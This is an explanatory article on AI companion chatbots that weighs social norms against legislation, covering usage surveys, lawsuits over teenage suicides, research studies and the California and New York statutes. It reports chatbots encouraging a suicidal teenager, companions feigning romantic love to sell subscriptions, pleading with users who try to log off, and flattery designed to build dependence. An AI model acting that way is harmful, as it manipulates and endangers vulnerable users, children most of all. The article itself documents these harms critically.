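# Social norms and formal rules as restraints on harmful AI companionship

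## AI companions, the harms at issue and the two kinds of restraint

An AI companion is a chatbot that maintains a friendly, supportive or romantic relationship with a user. Some companies build chatbots for that purpose, but many people form these relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, and the term covers that use too. Users often say that these chatbots give them comfort and company. Some users have been harmed, and families have sued over the suicides of teenagers who confided in chatbots.

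The two kinds of restraint in use are social norms, which work through approval and disapproval, and formal rules, which work through law. People who agree that some AI companions do harm still disagree about whether to rely on norms, legislation, or codes that industry drafts and a regulator enforces. Some would rely on none of these when the user is an adult.

### Companion apps and general chatbots

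Replika, launched in 2017, and Character.AI are among the best-known dedicated companion apps. Replika's maker markets it as an AI friend. On Character.AI, users talk with simulations of fictional figures, celebrities or characters they have invented. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes companion characters as having distinct personalities and a strong tendency to affirm whatever the user tells them.

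A general assistant has no companion role to begin with, but a person might ask one for help with a message to a former partner and still be talking about the breakup an hour later. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, distinguishes companions from assistants by how companies present them. Companions are presented as sources of friendship and emotional support, and assistants as tools for tasks and information. eSafety's *Talking to machines*, a survey of children, reports that the boundary is blurring because both now offer memory, personalisation and human-like conversation. This complicates any restraint, because a rule for products sold as companions would not cover people who confide in an assistant, while a rule for every chatbot capable of companionship would also apply to homework helpers.

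### How many people use them

The Australian survey covered 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. Of these, 79% had used an assistant or a companion at some point, but only 8% had used a companion. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* estimates that this 8% represents around 200,000 children nationally, and reports that 4% had used a companion in the previous four weeks. Half of the children who had used assistants had done so for at least one personal or social reason, a broad category that includes advice about physical health. Among users of either tool, 22% had chatted about feelings or challenges and 17% had used it to "hang out" or talk about their interests.

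A much larger American figure often appears in the same debates. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's media, found in 2025 that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion (reported in The Donut, 2025). It defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The American sample was somewhat older, but this broad definition probably explains more of the ninefold gap.

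Adult figures depend just as heavily on the question. In the newest poll, from May 2026, 27% of American adults who use the internet reported significant emotional or social interactions with general chatbots, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026). A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the chatbot a friend. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and asked more directly what they used chatbots for. Only 4% named companionship, and 10% named emotional support or advice. The 4% figure is closer to what most people mean by having a companion than the broader measures, which include people who confide in a chatbot without thinking of it as a companion.

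Company figures are larger but less precise. Replika claims more than 42 million users, and Character.AI reportedly has 20 million monthly users, more than half of them under 24, according to Singapore Management University. Replika's total does not show how many of them still talk to it.

### The harms

Encouragement of self-harm is the gravest of these harms. A chatbot can produce messages that encourage it, or it can carry on as normal when a user discloses suicidal thoughts. A crisis protocol addresses the second failure. It is the procedure that the provider, the company offering the companion to the public, uses to detect such talk and direct the user to help. In October 2025 eSafety required four providers to describe their practices over the previous three months. Character.AI directed users to help when self-harm came up in their messages, but Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not.

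None of the four had a dependable way to establish a user's age. They relied on app store ratings or on users declaring their own age, so children could reach sexual role-play meant for adults. Over those three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography worldwide and Chai confirmed 504. These figures are counts of complaints from users of any age, so they can't be used to estimate how many children saw such material.

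Emotional dependence means relying on a companion in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other support or daily life. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of relationship research, describes design features that may encourage it, such as apps that unlock new abilities in return for frequent visits and bots that seem to need the user to come back. It also cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The respondents came from companion groups on social media, where the most committed users gather, and a survey taken at one moment cannot establish whether the high regard or the dependence came first.

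AI companions can displace human contact even without dependence, if a user spends an evening with a companion instead of with friends. This displacement has been limited for most teenagers. In the Common Sense survey, 80% of those who used companions spent more time with real friends than with the bots. The worry is about the rest, and about people who had few friends to begin with.

Users can also lose privacy, and may never notice. They tell a companion things they would tell a close friend, and a company holds the record. Of the Australian children who had used an assistant or companion, 32% had shared personal or potentially sensitive information with it.

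Vulnerable users are people who are more likely to suffer these harms because of age, illness, isolation or present distress. Vulnerability can be temporary. For example, an adult with no history of illness may be vulnerable in the month after a bereavement.

### What the deaths and lawsuits show

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after extensive conversations, some intimate and sexually explicit, with bots on Character.AI, a dedicated companion app. Futurism describes two lawsuits against Character.AI and its backer Google, alleging that the company released a reckless product that emotionally and sexually abused several minors. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, a general assistant.

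Chat logs are good evidence of what a chatbot did but weaker evidence of whether it caused harm. They record what the user disclosed, how the chatbot replied and whether any safeguard was triggered, and that record alone can be enough to show that a provider was at fault. But a person may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, and a log can't show what would have happened to them without the chatbot. A legal complaint also gives only one side's account, which would remain untested if the case settled.

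Individual cases cannot establish how often companions contribute to a death. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 1,800 of a service's 20 million users would die by suicide each year even if the service had no effect on anyone. Rates differ by age and country, so this figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. But if the service raised the risk by a tenth, about 180 more people would die each year, and nobody could identify them from case files, so detecting such an effect requires comparison groups.

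### A trial and a quasi-experiment

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, ran the cleanest comparison so far of a dedicated companion with an activity without AI. They randomly assigned 183 adults recruited online to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Daily screenshots confirmed that participants kept to the task, and 155 finished.

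The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering belonging and satisfaction with relationships) or in reported effects on their dealings with family and friends. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Participants who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly good ones. The 31 members of the Replika group who showed signs of psychological vulnerability reported no greater effect than the other 47. Among those who answered a follow-up four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group had continued using the chatbot, while 62% of the word-game group had continued playing.

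That last result counts against the idea that anyone who tries a companion gets hooked, but it is much less informative about people who seek one out. The participants had not chosen Replika, were paid, and were told not to disclose sensitive information, which removes much of what makes a companion intimate. With a sample of 155, the study could also have missed a small average effect, or a severe one in a few people.

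Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied people who had chosen to use Replika. They searched Reddit for users who wrote of "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these people with users whose earlier posts looked similar, drawn from three groups: 5,849 people who posted in forums about general chatbots, 5,657 who posted in forums about voice assistants, and 6,770 who did not post about AI assistants at all. They used software trained on support forums to estimate the share of each person's posts that expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

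Language associated with loneliness was 91% higher among Replika users than in the general-chatbot group, 106% higher than in the voice-assistant group and 63% higher than among people who posted about neither. For suicidal thoughts, the differences were 52%, 28% and 38%. A second calculation measured how much each group changed from the year before to the year after, then subtracted the comparison group's change from that of the Replika users. It also showed significant increases on both measures relative to all three groups, but they were small, between 0.4 and 0.6 for loneliness and between 0.6 and 1.4 for suicidal thoughts, apparently in percentage points of a person's posts. The earlier percentages are much larger because they are relative to a low starting level.

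Matching on past posts cannot rule out the most likely alternative explanation, that people may take up a companion just as their lives get worse, after a death or a breakup that doesn't show in their earlier posts. The date of a first forum post is also not the date of first use, and joining a forum where people discuss loneliness may change how a person writes. Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 companion users, who described both emotional support and a risk of relying on it too much.

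The two results are compatible. Light, assigned use over three weeks caused adults no measurable harm on average. People who chose to use Replika and posted about it later wrote more about loneliness and suicide, but the data don't show why. Neither study examines children separately, though most of the lawsuits and many of the laws concern them.

Guingrich and Graziano summarise a four-week trial with 981 ChatGPT users. Participants who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence. The effects were very small, and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

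### Attachment and addiction

Campaigners and journalists often call people's bonds with AI companions attachment or addiction, but psychologists use both words more strictly. An attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, relies on as a secure base for exploring the world, and misses painfully when apart. Addiction involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or persisting with it despite harm.

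A team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo assessed 12 studies of robots and chatbots against those definitions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that the team concluded people do form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not prove either true attachment or a distinct addiction. The logs of the review's original literature search had not survived, so the team had to reconstruct its set of studies, which is not exhaustive.

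*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that all four markers of attachment appear in companion use, and that companions also evoke the urge to care for another being. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and endless information-seeking. According to Neuroscience News, they studied 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted or feared they were. Those posts are enough to describe a problem but not to estimate how common it is.

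Whether clinicians recognise a disorder matters less for restraint than the dispute suggests. A user who cannot cut down and has stopped seeing friends has a problem either way. The label does matter when a legislature wants to justify a ban by analogy with gambling or drugs, but the evidence for that analogy is thin.

### Norms, rules and where they act

A social norm is a shared expectation about how people should behave, enforced by approval and disapproval rather than by courts. Stigma is disapproval that attaches to a person, in this case for having a relationship with an AI. Public opinion in the United States could support a norm against AI companions. More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than think they help (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Pew Research Center). For loneliness,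 39% said chatbots hurt and 19% said they help (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*). But a person can believe chatbots hurt their users without thinking any worse of a neighbour who talks to Replika.

A formal rule is a duty set by law or by a regulator and backed by penalties or lawsuits. Several American states now impose such duties on providers of companion chatbots. Co-regulation is a closely related approach in which industry drafts a code that a regulator approves and can enforce.

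| Lever | Kind | Who applies it | To whom | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Norm | Family, friends, the public | User | Ridicule, loss of standing |
| Public criticism | Norm | Press, campaigners, customers | Provider | Lost reputation and business |
| Professional code | Norm | Professional body | Members, such as therapists who advise users or engineers who work for providers | Censure, expulsion |
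| Company policy | Norm | Provider | User | Warning, suspension, closed account |
| App store policy | Norm | Store operator | Provider | Higher age rating, removal from the store |
| Age limit | Rule | Legislature or regulator | Provider, which must keep young users out | Fine or lawsuit |
| Disclosure duty (a notice that the user is talking to an AI) | Rule | Legislature or regulator | Provider | Fine or lawsuit |
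| Ban on a feature | Rule | Legislature or regulator | Provider | Fine or lawsuit |
| Required crisis protocol | Rule | Legislature or regulator | Provider | Fine or lawsuit |
| Duty of care (a general obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm) | Rule | Courts | Provider | Damages |
| Co-regulatory code | Rule | Regulator, using industry's draft | Provider | Civil penalty |

Stigma acts on the user. It can discourage someone from starting or continuing with a companion, but it doesn't change the product. The formal rules in the table all act on the provider, and none of them punishes a person for having a companion. They can still restrict users, since an age limit imposed on a company can lock a teenager out of an account. Company policy is harder to classify because a provider enforces its terms against users, but only its own interest makes it keep its promises about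 its chatbot, unless a law or contract makes them binding.

Social norms and formal rules work together in practice. Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations, the standards behind the questions that the regulator, eSafety, put to the four providers, are not themselves enforceable. But providers must answer the questions or face a maximum penalty of A$825,000 per contravention, according to eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026). eSafety publishes what it learns, so the legal duty to answer contributes to public criticism. Since 9 March 2026, enforceable codes in Australia have also covered AI companions, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Chub AI had already withdrawn from the country on 1 October 2025, two weeks before the formal notice, while eSafety was still discussing the expectations with it. Its adult users in Australia lost the service along with the children.

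## The case for relying on social norms

Social norms can restrain people without taking their AI companions away. A mother might ask her son whom he was talking to at midnight, or a friend might remark that the companion seems to be taking up every weekend. An adult who thinks the friend is wrong can carry on as before. The case for norms is that they influence behavior at home that regulators don't see, can change without legislation, don't require anyone to upload identification, and leave adults free to disagree about what a good relationship is.

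In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described four constraints on behaviour, namely law, norms, markets and architecture, which online means the software. Norms work partly through other people's disapproval, but people also absorb them and may hold back before anyone objects. One of Lessig's examples is the norm that a person can buy a newspaper but not a friend. Subscribing to an AI companion comes close to buying a friend, which may explain some of the unease about these products.

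Lessig also pointed out that a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child but a website can't, so any law or norm that depends on the customer's age is harder to enforce online. Parents know how old their own children are, so a norm among parents against companion apps would need no age assurance, but a norm among providers against sexual role-play with children would need it as much as a law would. Lessig proposed combining law with parental judgement, without a database of identities. The law would require browsers to offer a "kids mode", parents would switch it on, and websites would have to block harmful material from any browser that signalled that it was on.

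Norms only sometimes adapt faster than statutes. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, notes that email changed how soon colleagues expect a reply, and suggests that companions could change how available and open people expect each other to be. But Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, give the example of medicine, where the expectation that doctors decide for their patients took a century to give way to shared decisions.

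### What holds a norm in place

In *Norm nudging* (2023), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms by the beliefs that sustain them. A descriptive norm is a pattern of behaviour that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most of their reference network (the people whose conduct matters to them in making that choice) follows it. This belief is called an empirical expectation. A social norm, in Bicchieri's strict sense, also requires a normative expectation, which is the belief that most of the network thinks they ought to follow it.

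Driving on the right is a descriptive norm. When Sweden switched sides on 3 September 1967, the government needed new road signs, and also a huge media campaign so that every driver would expect the others to switch. Paying tax honestly is often a social norm, because it costs money and many people will do it only if they expect others to pay and to disapprove of cheats. The Italian habit of drinking coffee in the morning is neither, because Italians would drink it whatever their neighbours did, so news about the neighbours would not change the habit.

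Companion use could be any of these. A teenager who downloads Character.AI because the whole class has it is following a descriptive norm. A man who talks to Replika because nobody else is awake is more like the coffee drinker, and telling him what other people do at that hour is unlikely to change his behavior much. Acceptance, at least, may depend on expectations. A participant in *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), a study of AI romance in China, thought that people would become more likely to accept such relationships if the social consensus shifted.

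Critics of using norms in this way call it hidden manipulation, because people whose beliefs about others have changed may not know why their own behaviour changed too. Bicchieri answers that people are seldom aware of everything that influences them, and that they can still choose as long as the alternatives stay open and visible. Her answer is a better defence of messages about how other people behave than of ridicule, which leaves the alternatives open but makes one of them painful.

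### Neighbours and cattle

The classic evidence that norms can keep order without the courts comes from Shasta County, California, where Robert Ellickson interviewed landowners for *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986). On land the county had designated "closed range", cattle owners legally had to pay for any damage their animals did on a neighbour's property. On "open range", they generally did not have to pay for accidental trespass on unfenced land. Neighbours settled disputes the same way on both. Almost everyone believed owners were responsible for their animals, and lawyers and insurance adjusters knew less than the landowners about where each rule applied.

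A landowner who found a stray animal would telephone its owner, who would fetch it and apologise. Neighbours put up with small losses, kept a rough mental account of who owed whom, and gossiped about anyone who owed too much. If gossip failed, they might herd the animals somewhere inconvenient, complain to officials or, rarely, claim money. The system worked because neighbours dealt with one another over many things, including water, fences and the volunteer fire department, and expected to go on doing so for years. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of the book based on this research, presents the findings as a challenge to "legal centralism", the belief that the state is the foundation of political order.

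Families and close friends have ties of the same sort. A husband can bring up his wife's evenings with an AI companion as one matter among many in their marriage, and he is better placed than any regulator to judge whether they are harming her. But a conversation on a phone is harder to see than stray cattle in a neighbour's field. Norms reach private conduct only if someone close to the user notices it or the user has absorbed the norm.

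Sanctions in Shasta County could also be violent. Six landowners told Ellickson they had threatened to kill trespassing animals, and he learned of two people who had shot some. Most residents thought retaliation should go no further than getting even, and they had to keep living beside the people they punished. A stranger who posts a video mocking people with AI partners doesn't have that reason to hold back.

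An established norm can also defeat a law that departs too far from it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000), called this the problem of sticky norms. If a statute condemns some conduct much more severely than police officers, prosecutors and jurors do, they hesitate to arrest, charge and convict. The public sees that the law isn't enforced and concludes that the conduct can't be so bad, which strengthens the old norm. A law only slightly stricter than prevailing opinion is more likely to work, because officials' sense of duty outweighs their mild reluctance to enforce it. Enforcement then turns opinion a little further against the conduct, and the legislature can make the law stricter. Kahan's examples included drunk driving and domestic violence.

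The reluctant enforcers of rules on AI companions would often be parents. A father who thinks a companion is a harmless toy might lend his daughter his account to get round an age limit, and fining the provider would not change his mind. Nadler (2017) argues that people's response to a law also depends on which groups they feel committed to. If so, an age limit that wins over parents in one community could provoke resistance in another.

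### How restraint could spread

Small differences between groups can decide whether a norm spreads at all. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In one example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the next, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

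If a second person with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else has seen enough people riot to join in. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would report a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other.

In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, with thresholds expressed as shares of the crowd, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops at a share r where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25 people out of 100, and varied only the standard deviation. As it increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to six. Just above that value, the number jumped to nearly 100.

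The same arithmetic applies to restraint. Suppose that 100 parents at a school are deciding whether to keep their children off companion apps, and that their thresholds run from 0 to 99. If they can all see each refusal, all 100 end up refusing. But if the parent with a threshold of 1 refuses without telling anyone, the parent with a threshold of 2 still sees only one refusal, and the process stops at two. One outspoken parent could therefore lead a whole school to refuse, which is encouraging, but two similar schools could also end up with opposite norms. Real groups may be less fragile than this example, since Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact make-up of the group.

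### When people hide their companions

Many users keep their companions secret. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, said the worst part was being unable to tell anyone. Another watched videos mocking people who turn to AI for emotional support, read the comments, and began to wonder whether it was wrong. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found users discussing whether and how to tell their families, though some human partners were supportive.

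These people believed that others disapproved, and they kept their companions anyway. Social expectations seem to have affected what they admitted more than what they did. This is a problem for the case for norms, because friends can't express concern about a relationship they haven't been told about. However, studies of people in AI relationships leave out those who never started one because of disapproval, so they can't show how many people it deterred.

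Secrecy also makes it hard to know what is normal. Bicchieri describes how students who overestimate drinking on campus may drink more than they want to, to fit in. This is a case of pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm because they misjudge what others do or think. People whose friends all hide their AI companions could underestimate how common companion use is, while someone who spends time in a Replika forum could overestimate it.

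Granovetter showed that friends can distort a person's sense of how many people have joined in, even when everyone acts openly. In one case, a person will join once half the crowd has joined, and 48 of 100 people have done so. If 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of whom have joined, and each friend counts double, the perceived share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. A teenager with a few close friends on Character.AI could similarly conclude that most people use it.

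Publishing accurate figures might correct such errors, but the choice of figure matters. Bicchieri warns that campaigns presenting corruption as both common and wrong have backfired, because people took its frequency as a sign that it was acceptable. A school could make the same mistake by telling parents that most American teenagers have tried an AI companion and that this is a serious problem. Publishing the much lower Australian figure for recent use would be safer, but it might make the few children who do use companions less willing to tell anyone.

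A campaign based on disapproval might not be able to say truthfully that most people disapprove. In the Pew poll, fewer than half of Americans thought that chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness. Even a true claim about majority disapproval might not persuade people that the behaviour is rare. In an experiment by Bicchieri and colleagues, participants who learned that most players of a dice game disapproved of lying for money still inferred that a considerable number had lied.

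### Whether there is a norm yet

AI relationships may have no settled norms to publicise or enforce. For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 Chinese-speaking adults who had formed close relationships with chatbots, most of them romantic. Nineteen were women, the average age was 26, and they lived in Asia, Europe, North America and Australia. Seventeen used ChatGPT. Zhang and Xie conclude that these relationships exist in a "normative vacuum", where no convention establishes what is legitimate or appropriate, and they call the resulting doubt normative uncertainty.

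One woman was confused at first about whether she could have both a boyfriend and an AI partner. Another was hurt when her companion, during a role-played date, chatted happily with someone else. She had assumed a romantic partner would be loyal, but had never specified this in its settings. A third participant wondered why he was talking to ChatGPT when he had friends. Most participants had no clear idea what future their relationship could have.

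"Vacuum" overstates the case, because participants knew the stereotype that AI intimacy is deviant or pathological, and some felt ashamed. But this disapproval was of having such a relationship at all, so it gave them no guidance on how many hours are too many or when to tell a partner. In Bicchieri's terms, they had a normative expectation but only a vague empirical one, since they knew little about how other users behave. A norm that reduced harm without shaming every user would have to be more specific. The study can't show how common this uncertainty is, because it had 25 participants, recruited mainly from a platform where people openly discuss these relationships.

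Reinecke and colleagues propose a way to find out which expectations people bring to AI. They describe human relationships by four functions: care, transaction (a fair exchange of benefits), hierarchy and mating. Americans in an earlier survey expected siblings to show strong care, with little exchange or hierarchy and no sexual element. Researchers would ask similar questions about a human and an AI in the same role, such as how important it is for a human or AI teacher to encourage a student. A second group would then judge stories in which an AI meets an expectation or violates one, for instance by dismissing a user's sadness. Reinecke and colleagues predict that people will largely resist norms that call for flirtation between humans and AI or for care that requires sacrifice, but have not yet run the surveys.

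Supporters of norms can reply that unsettled norms are the easiest to shape. Kahan's argument partly supports this, because the resistance he described comes from settled opinions. Users have also begun to make their own norms. The woman with a boyfriend decided there was nothing wrong with getting practical support from him and emotional support from the AI. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), another interview study, found that contact with other users softened the stigma people met offline. This contact also gave them outside opinions, which they could not get from a chatbot that mostly reflected their own.

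Fellow users may be the most persuasive messengers. Bicchieri cites an experiment in an American hotel, where guests reused their towels more often after reading that most other guests reused theirs. The effect was larger when the message referred to people who had stayed in the same room. By that logic, the times when other Replika users log off would matter more to a Replika user than the public's opinion of Replika users. But the hotel message had no effect when other researchers tried it in Europe, so anyone planning a similar message for Replika users would need to test it first.

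A norm of moderation is unlikely to begin in a forum of devoted users. Providers can also shape early norms through their advertising and through what the companion tells the user about their relationship.

### Users and companies

Social norms restrain users more than the companies that profit from them. An AI "girlfriend" confessed its attraction to one of Zhang and Xie's participants after they had exchanged only a few sentences, and proposed taking the relationship further. The participant saw this as an attempt to sell a subscription. A person who feigned love for money would risk losing their friends if found out, but the company behind the app risked little more than losing a customer.

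Shasta County had a similar problem with Frank Ellis, a large rancher who let his cattle roam and cared little what the neighbours thought. When gossip failed, they reported him to the Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would care what other ranchers thought, but he didn't. One neighbour, Doug Heinz, eventually sued him for $750 and settled for $300 plus $100 towards his lawyer's fees, which Ellis's insurer paid in full. By then Heinz was also campaigning for the county to change the law on that stretch of land. A provider has even fewer ties to its users than Ellis had to his neighbours, since it may be in another country and deals with each user over only one thing.

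Companies have reputations to protect, and public pressure can change what they do. Zhang and Xie recount that Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and restored it after an outcry from users who wanted it back. That pressure worked against restraint. Professional codes could encourage restraint, but only if companies follow them even when doing so costs money.

Lessig thought that norms might be the best form of regulation in a small, close-knit community, but that the most effective way to regulate behaviour online was to regulate the code. He used smoking to illustrate the choice. A government can pay for advertisements that make smoking less acceptable, or it can require manufacturers to reduce the nicotine in cigarettes. The advertisements depend on smokers caring what other people think, while the nicotine limit changes the product for all of them. A similar rule for AI companions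 might forbid them from declaring love to a new user, which would protect even someone who had told nobody about the app.

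## The case for legislation, and what the laws require

Legislation can protect people whose friends and family know nothing about their AI companions. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's newest chatbot law in October 2026, she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Hochul said the boy had never told his parents that he meant to harm himself but had told a chatbot, which encouraged him.

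### Why supporters want laws

Providers gain when users find it hard to leave. A provider that charges a flat subscription benefits when attachment makes users reluctant to cancel, though each extra reply adds to its computing bill. Providers that rely on advertising or in-app purchases profit more directly from the time users spend. A large enough fine can change these incentives. Senator Josh Hawley, who sponsors a federal bill on chatbots, argued that no amount of profit justifies destroying families, according to Medill (2026). Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* argues that a product designed to create dependence can do harm even if it never mentions self-harm and the user always knows it is a machine.

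The defence that users choose their companions is weak for children. A 13-year-old can accept the terms of service without being able to foresee what months of flattery might do. New York's new law voids any contract term that waives a provider's liability under it, so a user's acceptance of the terms doesn't release the company from that liability. The argument about foresight weakens as children get older, and it doesn't justify restrictions on healthy adults.

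Competition may also put restrained companies at a disadvantage. Suppose one provider stops its companion from pleading with users who try to log off. If the pleading works, a rival that still allows it will keep its users for longer. A law that binds both companies removes that advantage. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that careful companies lose users to careless ones. A law also has to reach the whole market. When China's rules took effect in July 2026, the largest platforms shut down their customised personas almost immediately while smaller apps kept running, according to Just Security.

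A court can compensate an injured person, which disapproval can't do, but that alone doesn't justify a new statute, because families were already suing before California's first companion law took effect. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer-protection laws, according to the Associated Press story *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026). A statute can add a definite duty, such as referring suicidal users to a helpline, so that a family need not first persuade a court that a reasonable company would have done so. The family would usually still have to prove that the company's failure caused the harm.

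### California's two statutes

California's first law on AI companions, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a notice that the companion is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Providers must also have a crisis protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line.

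SB 243 gives more protection to users the provider knows are minors. The provider must tell them they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, providers must report annually how many crisis referrals they made, and the state must publish data from those reports.

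Because these duties depended on the provider knowing a user's age, providers had a reason not to ask. SB 1119, titled Adam's Law and signed on 10 September 2026, removes that reason. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a provider must either establish each user's age or give every user the protections it would give a child.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how providers can establish a user's age. Another California law requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to send apps a signal that places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. If the signal can't establish the user's age, for instance because the person is using a web browser, the provider must follow the standard in California's social media law. The draft regulations under that law accept government identification and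 age estimates based on a user's face, but not a user's own declaration. A provider can also exclude children altogether, in which case it must do little more than check users' ages and publicly describe how it does so.

Providers that admit children face many more duties from 1 July 2027. By default, they must turn off push notifications and the companion's memory of earlier conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. For users aged 16 or 17, the provider can leave memory on if it has effective controls to stop long histories from weakening the safeguards.

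The law also lists 14 kinds of behaviour that providers must take reasonable measures to prevent. They include a companion expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or to feel emotion, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. "Reasonable measures" is a standard of effort, so one bad reply would not necessarily break the law.

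If a provider determines that a child is at credible and imminent risk of attempting suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If notifying the parent would put the child at risk of serious harm, it must use the crisis line. A provider that has notified a parent, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could help a family show what the companion told their child.

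Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion, the provider must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also have an independent audit by the start of 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably include most makers of dedicated companion apps, are exempt from the audits until 2032.

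When SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, it will repeal SB 243's special duties to known minors, but most of the replacements start six months later. On a plain reading, California will not require the three-hourly reminder for children in the first half of 2027. The general crisis protocol and the notice for users who might mistake the companion for a human will remain. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 1119, the industry group TechNet had raised concerns that the bill overlapped with SB 243. The repeal deals with the overlap, but a later repeal date would have avoided the gap in protection.

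### New York's notice and its twelve barred features

New York's first law covers users of every age. Providers must notify users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours if it continues, though the opening notice is required no more than once a day. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the effective date as 5 November 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), which contains the full statute, shows that providers must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring users to crisis services.

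Hochul signed the second law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state attorney general's office, which will enforce the law, helped develop it with Common Sense Media. The bill passed the state Assembly unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

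The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, several of which concern the chatbot's relationship with the user. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of emotion, or that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It may not flatter the user, present personal opinions, make emotional appeals or ask unprompted questions about feelings. It may not use health or other personal information from a previous session, or information it acquired more than twelve hours earlier.

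The list also covers sexually explicit material, deception about whether the chatbot is a machine, and output that promotes suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse. A chatbot may not encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help, and a provider may not let the pursuit of engagement override safeguards. The attorney general can add, by regulation, any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors.

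These bans apply to known minors and to anyone whose age the provider has not checked. Unless regulations set other methods, a provider can take a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be under 18. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the provider, and must delete the information after the check. Under the statute, a provider that offers none of the twelve features to anyone doesn't need to check ages, although LaCasse describes age verification as compulsory. New York therefore leaves companies much the same choice as California does between establishing which users are adults and treating all users as children.

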